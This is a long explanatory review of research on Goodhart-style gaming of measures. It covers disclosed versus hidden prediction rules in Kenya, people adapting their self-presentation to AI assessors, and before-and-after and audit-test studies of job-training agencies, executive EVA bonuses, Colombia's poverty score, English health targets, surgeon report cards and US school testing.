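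| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In force but hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In force and disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Forecast for disclosure, from the cost estimates | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Someone who compared the two rules on data from the unrewarded weeks would have picked the standard rule, which was more accurate on that data but became the less accurate of the two once participants could see how it worked.

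Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the strategy-robust rule's by 9.3%, so their method removed 59% of the increase. The 2020 version of the paper put the smaller increase at about 8%, using three traits and roughly a fifth as many weeks of disclosed rules. Even the newer estimates have standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35% for the standard rule and from about 1% to 18% for the strategy-robust rule.

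Both percentages use the error of the hidden standard rule as the baseline. This is the right comparison for a lender that now keeps a standard rule secret and is considering publishing a better one. The strategy-robust rule performed about 11% worse when published than when hidden.

The bottom row of the table fits the theory less well. The cost estimates implied that disclosure would double the standard rule's error, but it did much less damage, even though the researchers had asked focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with everyone who enrolled. The strategy-robust rule still did better, but it was designed for more gaming than took place.

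Phone use also revealed little to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or in scores on an intelligence test. For intelligence, the right payment was either nothing or $10, so paying everybody $5 would give an error of exactly $5. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) show in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the standard rule's expected error without gaming was $4.97. If gaming added more than $0.03 to that error, the rule would be worse than ignoring the phone. The pooled figures also cover traits that phones predict far better, notably how active a person is on the phone. A 23% rise in error therefore can't be carried over to a credit score that starts out accurate.

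The choice of traits probably made the effect look larger than usual. The researchers favoured traits for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this tends to select rules sensitive to manipulation. This criterion was not in their original plan. A power cut, a lost week of data and a coding error that ruined one trait also disrupted the experiment. The strategy-robust rules still did better when the researchers included the affected weeks they could recover.

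Few lenders could pay customers at random for months before adopting a rule. A cheaper option is to ask people to guess the manipulation costs. In the 2020 version, 177 people, including researchers and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The costs implied by their guesses correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones. According to the appendix, survey-based costs should give about four-fifths of the improvement for the disclosed income rule, but none for the intelligence rule. These are model predictions, and nobody has tested the survey-based rules on real participants.

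### Guessing at a hidden rule

Hiding the rule worked fairly well in Kenya. The standard rule's error was only slightly higher when people were trying to beat a hidden rule than in weeks without rewards. Participants still changed their behavior, but often in the wrong direction. When the app offered money for resembling a high earner without explaining how, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those estimates are too noisy to show much on their own, but the pattern holds across all the rules. When the rule was hidden, 61% of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction, and 21% did so by more than chance would easily explain, whereas about three-quarters went in the right direction when the rule was disclosed.

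Standard strategic classification assumes that people respond perfectly, so it can't account for such mistakes. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the Kenyan results in support of their alternative, in which every change a person makes takes effort, including the useless ones.

The participants who couldn't see the rule had only the label "high income earner" and their own idea of how such a person uses a phone. Job applicants often know even less, and may have heard only that software will read their answers.

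### Adapting to what people think an AI wants

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, who knew very little about their assessment beyond whether an AI or a person would conduct it. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them. The researchers attribute this to a widespread belief that AI values analysis over feeling and intuition.

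The researchers surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company hadn't said who or what was assessing them, but most suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected it more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.12).

A pilot study tested whether freelancers seeking real work describe themselves differently when an AI assesses them. The researchers advertised two identical event-planner jobs on the platform Upwork. They told applicants for one job that an AI would assess their applications, and applicants for the other that a human would. Applicants had to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Among 278 applicants, the average was 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed job. However, the researchers alternated their invitations between the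 jobs but couldn't guarantee random assignment. Different people may also have chosen to apply once they knew who would assess them, so the gap could come from who applied rather than from how they presented themselves.

Study 1 avoided that problem by randomly assigning 513 people to an AI or a human assessor, although the college was imaginary. Those facing the AI rated themselves as less intuitive and their approach to a task as more analytical. The analytical ratings averaged 6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which puts the average person facing the AI above about two-thirds of those facing a human. Beliefs about what the assessor valued differed far more than behaviour did, with people much more likely to think that the AI valued analytical qualities than that a human did.

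In a sample that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations. It was larger among younger people. The researchers also tested participants' knowledge of AI and found no clear sign that it mattered.

### Who would pass a cut-off

Comparing AI with human assessment alone doesn't show which of the two distorts people's answers more, so Study 3 included a group who described how they approach tasks with no mention of an assessor. Their average on the analytical scale was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. The AI assessor therefore raised the average by more than twice as much as the human one. The researchers treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, which seems reasonable, though people can also flatter themselves when nobody is judging.

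At least four days later, participants described themselves again, and many now had a different assessor. This let the researchers simulate a hiring decision. If an employer accepted everyone who averaged above 6, 27% of participants would get in under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

The figure shows that a modest change in the average can affect many individual decisions when many people are close to the cutoff. It probably overstates the AI's effect, because people's answers vary from day to day and some would cross the cutoff between two identical assessments. None of the studies measured how well anyone did the job, so they can't show whether the wrong people were selected or whether accuracy fell. As with gaming, the harm would depend on how unevenly people adapt, and differences in what they believe are another reason they might adapt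 unevenly.

### Changing the belief

Most of these answers had no consequences, so Studies 4 to 6 used a task with a modest real prize, a place in a pool of research participants. People ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score from 10 to 26, where 10 means that all four came first. In Study 4 the median was 16 for people facing an algorithm and 18 for those facing a person, a gap equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. Goergen and colleagues count this ranking as behaviour, but it is still a self-description, and nobody had to solve a problem analytically.

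If the belief causes the shift, changing the belief should change the self-description. In Study 5a, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then presented themselves much like people facing a human. Study 5b went further and asked for a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. The effect reversed:

| Study 5b | Median rank sum (lower is more analytical) |
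|---|---|
| Algorithm | 19 |
| Human | 20 |
| Algorithm, after writing about its grasp of intuition | 21 |

This is the best evidence that people were responding to what they believed about the criterion, since the algorithm was the same throughout. It has two weaknesses. Many people quit when they reached the writing task (Study 5a had 196 dropouts in that condition and fewer than 30 in each of the others), so those who stayed may have been more compliant. Participants in Study 5b were also told that it was a mistake to doubt the algorithm's understanding of emotion, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

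Employers sometimes promise that a human will make the final decision. In Study 6 this reduced the shift but didn't remove it. The effects in all the ranking studies were small, and nearly all the participants came from one online platform. But the effects recur across many samples and several kinds of task, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

In Kenya, people who were told the rule adapted to it, and the rule became less accurate. In Goergen and colleagues' studies, people adapted to a rule they had imagined. People can therefore start adapting before anyone outside the organisation knows the criterion, and they can guess it wrongly. An applicant who hides a talent for reading people because "the AI won't care" may lose a job that requires it. Adapting to an imagined rule isn't strictly gaming, because it may not affect the score or may even lower it, but it still makes the answers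 a less accurate guide to the person.

Telling people that an AI will assess them can change what they say, even if the criterion stays secret. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require organisations to disclose the use of AI in assessments.

Telling people more about how an AI judges them might reduce embellishment. The University of Georgia press release *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers who recorded video interviews. They embellished more when they expected an AI rather than a human to rate them. The AI rated embellishers as highly as candidates who honestly described the same qualifications, while human raters generally marked them down. But when the researchers explained that the system looked at facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, and that it rated qualities such as teamwork and work style, candidates were as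 authentic as those who expected a human. The release gives no effect sizes, so this result deserves less weight than the Kenyan one.

The two results needn't conflict. The Kenyan app showed people what each call and text was worth, which is enough to game a rule. The interviewees learned what kind of thing the system looked for but not how to earn points, so the explanation may have reduced their guessing without giving them much to exploit.

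## Before-and-after studies of measures that acquired stakes

Björkegren and colleagues could switch rewards on and off because they ran the app. Researchers can rarely do this with executive pay or hospital ratings. But organisations sometimes start to reward a number they have collected for years, and the old records show how it varied when nothing depended on it. If the records also include something close to the true goal, researchers can check whether the number became less closely linked to that goal after the rewards began.

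Before-and-after studies cover real jobs over many years, but nobody assigned the stakes at random. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the organisation may have had a reason for choosing that measure at that moment. Records of the true goal also tend to be poor, which is often why the organisation needed a proxy.

### Job-training agencies in the United States

Until 1998 the main federal training programme for poor Americans ran under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). It served about a million people a year with classroom courses, job-search help and temporary wage subsidies for on-the-job training (Heckman and Smith, 2011, *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*). Most people qualified because their family had a low income over the previous six months or received public assistance. Qualifying didn't guarantee a place,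 so local agencies had some choice over whom to enrol.

Agencies that met certain standards received extra money. In the early years the standards covered the share of trainees who had a job when they formally left the programme, their wages, and the agency's spending per trainee who left with a job. The programme was meant to raise people's skills and earning power, but an agency could do well on the measures by enrolling people who would soon have found work anyway.

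Around 1990 the Department of Labor began to replace these measures with *follow-up measures*, which recorded employment and earnings about three months after people left. Courty and Marschke used this change to test whether a measure's correlation with the true goal falls once the measure carries stakes. They report evidence "consistent with the existence of distortions". Sloof and van Praag call the support weak but don't say why.

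Whatever the exact estimates, one reason for caution is that the department phased out the cost measure when it brought in the follow-up measures. Courty and Marschke discuss the consequences in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). The cost measure had discouraged agencies from offering classroom vocational courses, which were expensive and raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. Once it was gone, agencies offered more of these courses and earnings gains fell. The follow-up measures seem to have encouraged more intensive training, which raised long-term earnings. Both reforms affected what trainees learned, so either could have changed the link between follow-up results and the true goal.

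The goal is also hard to measure. An agency's contribution is the difference between what its trainees earn and what they would have earned without training. Comparing their earnings before and after training doesn't measure this, because people tend to sign up after a few bad months and their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway. The National JTPA Study, a large randomised evaluation, estimated the average difference, but no experiment can observe what the same person would have earned both with and without training.

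Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in an earlier paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the short-run measures were only weakly related to long-run gains, and sometimes related in the wrong direction. This is a serious criticism of the measures, but it doesn't show that rewards made them worse. Agencies were already earning money based on such measures, and the measures may have been just as poor before anyone responded to them. If the follow-up measures were also weakly related to the goal at the start, their correlation with it had little room to fall, and a real fall would have been hard to detect.

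### What the agencies did with the calendar

The agencies' records are clearer evidence of gaming than the correlations. Under the early rules, an agency could report a trainee's employment status on any day within 90 days of the end of training. The best tactic was to report trainees with jobs immediately and the others as soon as they found one, or on the 90th day if they hadn't. Courty and Marschke's chapter puts the reported employment rate at 58.3%. It would have been 47.0% if agencies had reported everyone on the day their training ended, so choosing the date added 11.3 points without any improvement in training.

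Agencies were rewarded for reaching a standard by the end of the programme year, so how much reason an agency had to delay its reports depended on how close it was to the standard. Suppose the standard is 60%. An agency has reported on 100 people this year, and another 20 have finished training but have no job. It can report those 20 now or hold some of them over to next year.

| Employed among the 100 already reported | Jobless people reported this year | Final rate | Rate if all 20 were reported |
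|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 66 | 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 55 | 20 | 46% | 46% |

The first agency is so far ahead that it can report everyone in its backlog and still pass. The third has already failed, so it also reports everyone, to start the next year without a backlog. Only the middle agency delays reporting some people, which makes it look almost as good as the first. The final figures therefore exaggerate the performance of agencies near the standard but not of the others.

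The agencies behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They kept jobless trainees formally enrolled longer than employed ones but released them sooner in the last three months of the programme year. In those months, agencies far above or far below the employment standard released them most quickly. Slow paperwork or a poor local job market might explain a general delay, but it is hard to see how either would make the timing depend on an agency's distance from the standard.

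Some of the gaming seems to have harmed trainees. Agencies often cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people trained in June had smaller earnings gains. Earnings gains were also smaller at agencies that manipulated their reporting dates more. Courty and Marschke conclude that the manipulation used up staff time that could have gone into training. The comparison between agencies is weaker evidence, because a badly run agency might both train people poorly and have more need to improve its figures.

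Some evidence suggests that, under the follow-up measures, staff kept in touch with former trainees and offered help, such as transport allowances, so that the trainees would still have a job on the day of the check. This helped the trainees somewhat, but spending the money on training might have done more for their long-term earnings. Courty describes the programme's history as a loop: the federal agency sets measures, local managers learn to game them, and the federal agency finds out and changes them. A study that ends soon after a reform may therefore find little harm, because managers are still learning to game the new measures.

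### Executives paid on Economic Value Added

Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to company executives. *Residual income* is what remains of a company's profit after a charge for the capital it uses:

residual income = operating profit after tax − (cost of capital × capital employed).

A company that earns $12 million after tax on $100 million of capital that costs 10% has a residual income of $2 million. In the 1980s the consultancy Stern Stewart trademarked an adjusted version of this measure as Economic Value Added, or EVA. Many American companies began using it for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s.

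Sloof and van Praag identified 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had publicly announced they would pay board members for yearly improvements in EVA. At 71% of these companies, EVA was the only measure in the short-term bonus plan. They measured the true goal by shareholder return, meaning dividends plus the rise in the share price, relative to the S&P 500 index. They then calculated how closely improvements in EVA and shareholder return moved together at each company before and after adoption, using spans of eight and ten years on each side.

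Among the 34 adopters with enough data and a suitable comparison company, the average correlation over the eight-year spans fell from 0.295 to 0.070. Using the measure as a target may have spoiled it, but a similar drop could occur even if managers changed nothing.

A correlation calculated from eight yearly figures depends heavily on luck. Even if two quantities are unrelated, the calculated correlation will typically be about 0.38 above or below zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1 at every company. Some boards will find 0.5 in their own past figures, while others will find −0.3. The boards that find 0.5 have the most reason to adopt EVA, and in the following years the correlation at their companies will probably be much closer to 0.1. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

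There are signs that this happened with EVA. The comparison companies, matched to adopters by industry and size, had an average correlation of only 0.012 before the adoption date. Of the features Sloof and van Praag tested as predictors of adoption, only a high past correlation was statistically significant. They therefore built another comparison group, matching adopters to companies that didn't use EVA but had nearly the same correlation beforehand. Some adopters had correlations too high to match, which left 31 pairs.

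| Matched on | Years on each side | Adopters, before → after | Comparison companies, before → after | Extra fall among adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and size | 8 | 0.295 → 0.070 | 0.012 → 0.104 | 0.317 |
| Industry and size | 10 | 0.272 → 0.080 | 0.057 → 0.106 | 0.241 |
| Past correlation | 8 | 0.232 → 0.006 | 0.236 → 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Past correlation | 10 | 0.260 → 0.049 | 0.263 → 0.144 | 0.093 (could be chance) |

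In the groups matched on past correlation, the correlation also weakened at companies that never paid anyone for EVA. Their decline was about a quarter as large as the adopters' over eight years and more than half as large over ten. Someone who compared only the adopters before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the bonus.

The remaining fall suggests that EVA became a less accurate guide once executives' pay depended on it, but the evidence is not strong. Sloof and van Praag used one-sided tests, which can detect only a larger fall among adopters. The eight-year result has a p-value of 0.029. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

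But matching on past correlation may be too strict. If EVA really did track shareholder return more closely at the adopters than at other companies, less of the adopters' past correlation was luck, and it should have fallen less than the correlation at the matched companies, but it fell more.

### Was it gaming, and was shareholder return the right goal?

Under Courty and Marschke's other criterion, a fall in covariance is a sign of gaming that harms the goal. Sloof and van Praag conclude that the adopters gamed EVA, because their covariance fell relative to that of the comparison companies. But most of this difference comes from a rise in the comparison companies' covariance. With eight-year spans and matching by industry and size, it rose from 1.0 to 4.3, while the adopters' covariance fell from 1.7 to 0.9, a change that could be chance.

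Unlike correlation, covariance rises when profits and share prices swing more widely. In the groups matched on past correlation, the comparison companies' covariance more than doubled while their average correlation fell, so wider swings at some companies probably explain much of the rise. The case for gaming therefore depends on the assumption that the adopters' covariance would have risen just as much without the bonus, which is much less certain than the fall in correlation.

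Shareholder return is also an imperfect record of what executives achieve, because share prices respond to news about the future as well as the present. If a company announces an EVA bonus and investors expect better results, its share price may rise a year before EVA does. The correlation between EVA and shareholder return within each year would then fall even if the executives were doing exactly what shareholders wanted. Matching companies on their past figures doesn't rule this out, because only the adopters announced an EVA bonus.

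The EVA figures were approximate too. Sloof and van Praag calculated them from published accounts, using the same 10% cost of capital for every company and leaving out Stern Stewart's adjustments. They cite earlier research in which the adjusted and unadjusted versions correlated at 0.90, and their own results were similar with capital costs of 8% and 12%. Executives may still have been responding to a slightly different number from the one in the study.

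A 1997 study by James Wallace, cited by Sloof and van Praag, suggests how the executives may have responded. It found that companies with this kind of bonus sold more assets, made fewer new investments and used their remaining assets more intensively, as one would expect when the formula charges for capital. This response benefits shareholders if the company had been wasting capital, but harms them if executives turn down projects that would pay off only after several years. Wallace couldn't establish which was more common.

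Sloof and van Praag don't conclude that companies should stop using EVA. Their test can detect distortion but can't measure how much harm it does, and other measures of executive performance may well be worse.

### Colombia's poverty score

Some responses show up in the scores themselves, so researchers can detect them without a good record of the true goal. In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could receive certain social benefits. Local officials interviewed households about matters such as housing and education, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Urban households generally had to score 47 or lower to qualify. Officials didn't know the formula at first, but the government gave it to them in the late 1990s.

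Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover compared scores from before and after this release in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). The earlier scores were distributed smoothly around the cut-off. Later, many households scored just low enough to qualify and far fewer scored just above. This difference was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some local politicians used the benefits to win votes.

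Few other explanations fit this jump. A recession would lower scores generally, but it wouldn't make them pile up on one side of 47. The timing also fits, because officials could hardly aim for the cut-off before they knew how each answer affected the score. The most convincing evidence from the American agencies was also behaviour that changed near a threshold.

Researchers still can't tell from a pile-up how much less accurate the score became. Officials who changed a score from 52 to 46 may have been helping a family that was well off, or one that was poor in ways the formula missed. To tell these apart, researchers would need an independent measure of poverty for the same families. If they look only for a pile-up, they will also miss anyone who changed scores by varying amounts or moved them well below the cut-off.

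In Colombia, the people doing the measuring also responded to the stakes. Making it harder for households to hide their belongings would not have stopped an official from writing down false answers.

### English health targets

In the early 2000s the English health service set waiting-time targets, published ratings of its organisations and put senior managers' jobs at risk if results were poor. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the system in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Heckman and colleagues quote Bevan and Hood's description of the result as "hitting the target and missing the point".

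One target was for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. At some ambulance services, recorded response times bunched just under eight minutes and dropped sharply immediately after. Real journeys were unlikely to produce this pattern, so some staff had probably altered the records. Hospitals also had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them in time.

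In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues studied another target, for waiting times before planned hospital treatment. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't enforce its targets in the same way. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland. Governments were also spending more on health in these years, so England's figures alone couldn't separate the effect of the targets from that of the money.

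These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different targets. Waits for planned treatment could become shorter while some ambulance services falsified their times. Even for a single target, managers may make some real improvement and then alter the records to cover the remaining shortfall. Average performance would then improve, but the figures would become a worse guide to which hospital or ambulance service is best. Propper and colleagues' result is good evidence that the targets changed how long people waited, but it doesn't show that patients could trust the published figures when comparing hospitals.

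### Surgeons who choose their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart bypass surgery, with death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses, and can easily get a better rate by avoiding patients who have them.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues compared these states with others. According to the summary in Courty and Marschke's chapter, surgery patients were less severely ill after the report cards appeared, and the report cards reduced welfare overall. Dranove and colleagues also found that patients and hospitals became better matched, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

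A study of deaths among surgery patients alone could have missed this harm, because patients whom every surgeon turned down would not appear in the figures. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also following heart patients whether or not they had surgery. The same precaution applies to any measure that lets people choose their own cases, such as the average mark in an exam that weak pupils can miss.

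Critics feared that the American training agencies would likewise enrol the people most likely to find work, a practice known as *cream skimming*. Comparing the people who enrolled with everyone who was eligible can easily overstate this. Heckman and Smith split the process of joining the programme into stages. They found that large differences between groups came from the eligibility rules and from who had heard of the programme, which agency staff could do little about. They found some signs of cream skimming at the final stage, when staff had most control over who formally enrolled, but these were only suggestive, because people with better job prospects may also have been more determined to take up their places.

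Cream skimming also seems to have done less damage in job training than in heart surgery. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith estimated that it had only a small effect, good or bad, on the training programme's efficiency. The damage depends on how much the people turned away would have gained from training. If they would have gained no more than those who took their places, the agencies' choices made the measure less accurate without making the programme much less useful.

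## High-stakes measures checked against low-stakes ones

Most of the before-and-after studies lacked a good record of the true goal. Researchers who study American schools have a better one in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils in reading, maths and other subjects. No teacher's pay or pupil's graduation depends on the results. States also run their own tests, and often use them to reward or penalise schools, teachers and pupils. If a state's pupils gain far more on the state test than on NAEP over the same years, the state test has probably become a worse measure of what they know.

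Researchers call the second instrument an *audit test*. The part of a gain that reflects no wider learning, and so shouldn't carry over to such a test, is *score inflation*. The comparison works by subtraction:

gain on state test − gain on audit test = coaching, cheating and extra effort on the state test + differences in content + chance.

When pupils learn material that both tests cover, their scores rise on both, and the improvement cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other. Most changes in the population, such as an influx of weaker pupils, also cancel out, provided the same kinds of pupils take both tests. But chance or differences in the tests' content can produce a gap even if nobody games the state test.

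### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their results on a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Scores rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the rise was real learning. Koretz later called the gains on the state test "bogus", telling Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores had risen sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but fallen slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

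Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. Their answers support the audit, because teachers had little reason to play down their own success.

Texas reported such large gains on its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass it to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-graders in 1994 with fourth-graders in 1998. On NAEP's reading test, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations and pupils of colour 0.15, much like the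 rest of the country. On the TAAS reading test, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group.

Fourth-grade maths was a partial exception. Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national trend, although its TAAS gains were larger. The maths comparison is rougher because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures cover 1994 to 1998.

The two tests also gave different results for the reading gap between black and white fourth-graders in Texas. On NAEP, the gap was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS, it was about half as wide and had been shrinking. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent the most time on test preparation. They also mention a more innocent possible explanation, that the TAAS was so easy for some pupils that they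 already got nearly everything right and couldn't pull further ahead.

Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas's governor was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out that another team at the same institute had recently praised the state's NAEP results. The two papers used different data and methods, and their findings conflict less than the headlines implied. Texan pupils could be doing well for their backgrounds, and improving in maths, while the state test exaggerated the pace of improvement.

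### A check on the ranking of schools

A test can overstate average gains and still rank pupils or schools as accurately as before. To check whether it does, researchers need high-stakes and low-stakes scores for the same people. Klein and colleagues had both for about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three outside tests a few weeks after the TAAS.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
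|---|---|---|
| Outside science (multiple choice) and outside maths | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS maths and outside maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS reading and outside science (multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations normally get stronger when researchers average scores by school, because individual luck cancels out. This happened with the outside tests, but a school's average on the TAAS maths test was almost unrelated to its average on the outside maths test.

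This pattern could arise if some schools coached more than others. If a school raises all its pupils' scores by the same amount, the pupils keep their order within the school, but the school moves up relative to other schools. Differences between schools made up only about 8% of the variance in TAAS maths scores, so coaching could greatly change the ranking of schools while barely affecting the correlation across pupils. The test could therefore be a reasonable guide to pupils' performance even if it was useless for comparing schools.

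Schools with more poor pupils did worse on the outside tests, as usual, but on the TAAS maths test both the richest and the poorest schools did better than those in between. One possible explanation is that the pressure to raise scores is greatest in the lowest-scoring schools, which often have many poor pupils.

With only 20 schools, the correlation of 0.02 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.46, but that whole range is below the plausible range for the two outside tests (0.52 to 0.91). A more serious problem is that Klein and colleagues chose to study Texas because they had noticed this anomaly in a larger project, so part of the anomaly may be luck, as with the companies that adopted EVA. They also had no scores from before the stakes were introduced, and they warn against assuming that other Texas schools would show the same pattern.

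### Chicago and the problem of effort

Chicago's public schools introduced a tougher accountability policy in 1996–97, based on a commercial test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) found that maths and reading scores then rose sharply, compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Jacob had several years of records for individual pupils, so he could adjust for changes in who attended the schools (*High Stakes in Chicago*, Education Next).

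Pupils' scores rose on the Iowa test, but they did not make comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob attributes the rise largely to skills specific to the Iowa test and to greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made more of them repeat a year before they reached the grades where the test had high stakes, and shifted away from science and social studies. In the Indian bonus experiment, by contrast, pupils improved in the subjects that earned no bonus.

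Changes in effort make the audit harder to interpret. A pupil who used to leave the last page blank and now finishes it scores higher without knowing any more. This inflates the gain, but it may make the score more accurate, because the old score understated what the pupil could do. Pupils may also try less hard on the audit test. Klein and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect trends, since pupils who never try hard on NAEP will have their scores lowered equally at the start and the end. The argument is sound if effort on both tests is steady, but weaker for a city that has just attached consequences to one of them, because pupils may start trying harder on that test in the same year.

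### Teachers who change the answers

Some of the gains in Chicago came from cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms with two signs at once:

- Scores fluctuate unexpectedly. Pupils may leap ahead one year and fall back the next, since altered answers leave them with no knowledge to carry forward.
- Answers within the class form suspicious patterns. If a teacher fills in part of the answer sheets after collecting them, many pupils may have the same run of answers.

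A leap in scores and shared mistakes are much harder to explain innocently when they occur together. A very good teacher can produce a leap, and pupils who had the same lessons may make the same mistakes. Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. They describe this as a minimum, and a method of this kind would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers. Fairly small changes in incentives also had a strong effect on cheating. They then checked the method with a closely monitored retest, in which scores fell in the classrooms it had flagged.

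Cheating on this scale can't explain much of a citywide rise, but a few cheats can dominate the top scores, like the job applicants who saw the marking scheme in advance. If honest classes' gains follow a normal distribution and 5% of classes cheat, each adding 2.5 standard deviations to its gain, the average gain rises by only an eighth of a standard deviation. Yet cheating classes make up about two-thirds of the 5% of classes with the largest gains.

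*Source of Lake Wobegon* also focuses on cheating and test security. It disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores through test preparation, and objects that the evidence consists largely of studies like an early one of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. That objection doesn't apply to Kentucky, Texas or Chicago, where anyone can look up the tests. But the concern about security is fair. Texan teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, while trained consultants administered NAEP, so the gap between the two sets of scores may reflect cheating as well as coaching.

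### What the score is meant to stand for

Most teachers who prepare pupils for a test don't cheat, and whether their work counts as improvement depends on what the person using the score wants from it. Suppose a state's maths standards cover ten topics, but the test covers the same four every year. At first, pupils can answer 50% of the questions on each topic. Teachers notice the pattern and shift lessons from the other six topics to those four. Pupils can now answer 80% of the questions on the tested topics and 40% on the rest.

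The average score rises from 50 to 80, but average knowledge across all ten topics rises only from 50 to 56, because knowledge of the six untested topics falls to 40 ((4 × 80 + 6 × 40)/10 = 56). If the state cares only about the four tested topics, the whole gain is improvement. If it cares equally about all ten, teachers have reallocated effort, and 24 of the 30 points are inflation. If teachers had instead taught a trick that works only with the test's usual wording, that would be gaming whichever topics the state cares about.

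An audit's result depends on its content in the same way. An audit test on all ten topics would show a gain of 6 points, and one on the six neglected topics would show a loss of 10. When a state test and NAEP diverge, NAEP has the advantage that a national panel agreed on its content, so it comes closer to what people outside the state mean by "reading" or "maths". That doesn't automatically make NAEP right.

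A common proposal is to match the test closely to the curriculum, so that teaching to the test means teaching the right things. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that this is not enough. In Education Week (2008), he noted that KIRIS was based on standards yet produced some of the most serious score inflation on record. He blames predictability, because teachers can inflate scores only if they know something about the content, format or scoring of this year's test. Close alignment can make that easier by drawing attention to the particular way the standards present a skill. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's version looked much the same. Klein and colleagues suggest regular audits and computer-based tests that draw on thousands of questions.

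### The gap since 2009

A gap between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP, similar to the one found in the 1990s, persists. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, matched two-year changes on the two kinds of test between 2009 and 2024. It used only periods in which a state kept its test comparable and left out the pandemic years. Across 628 pairs, scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more on the state tests. Two earlier studies, one of four states in the 1990s and one of 26 states in 2003–05, had put the two-year gap at 0.08. Between 2022 and 2024, scores rose by 0.05 on state tests and didn't change on NAEP.

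An average gap across hundreds of comparisons is hard to explain by chance. It could come from inflation, or from teachers properly concentrating on what their state asks them to teach. The three researchers don't settle on a cause.

They also estimated that the true changes on the two tests have had a correlation of about 0.61 since 2015, though it could be as high as 0.87 if state results contain more error than the main analysis assumes. By their estimates, if one state reports a gain 0.10 standard deviations larger than another's, the best guess is that its NAEP gain was only about 0.02 larger.

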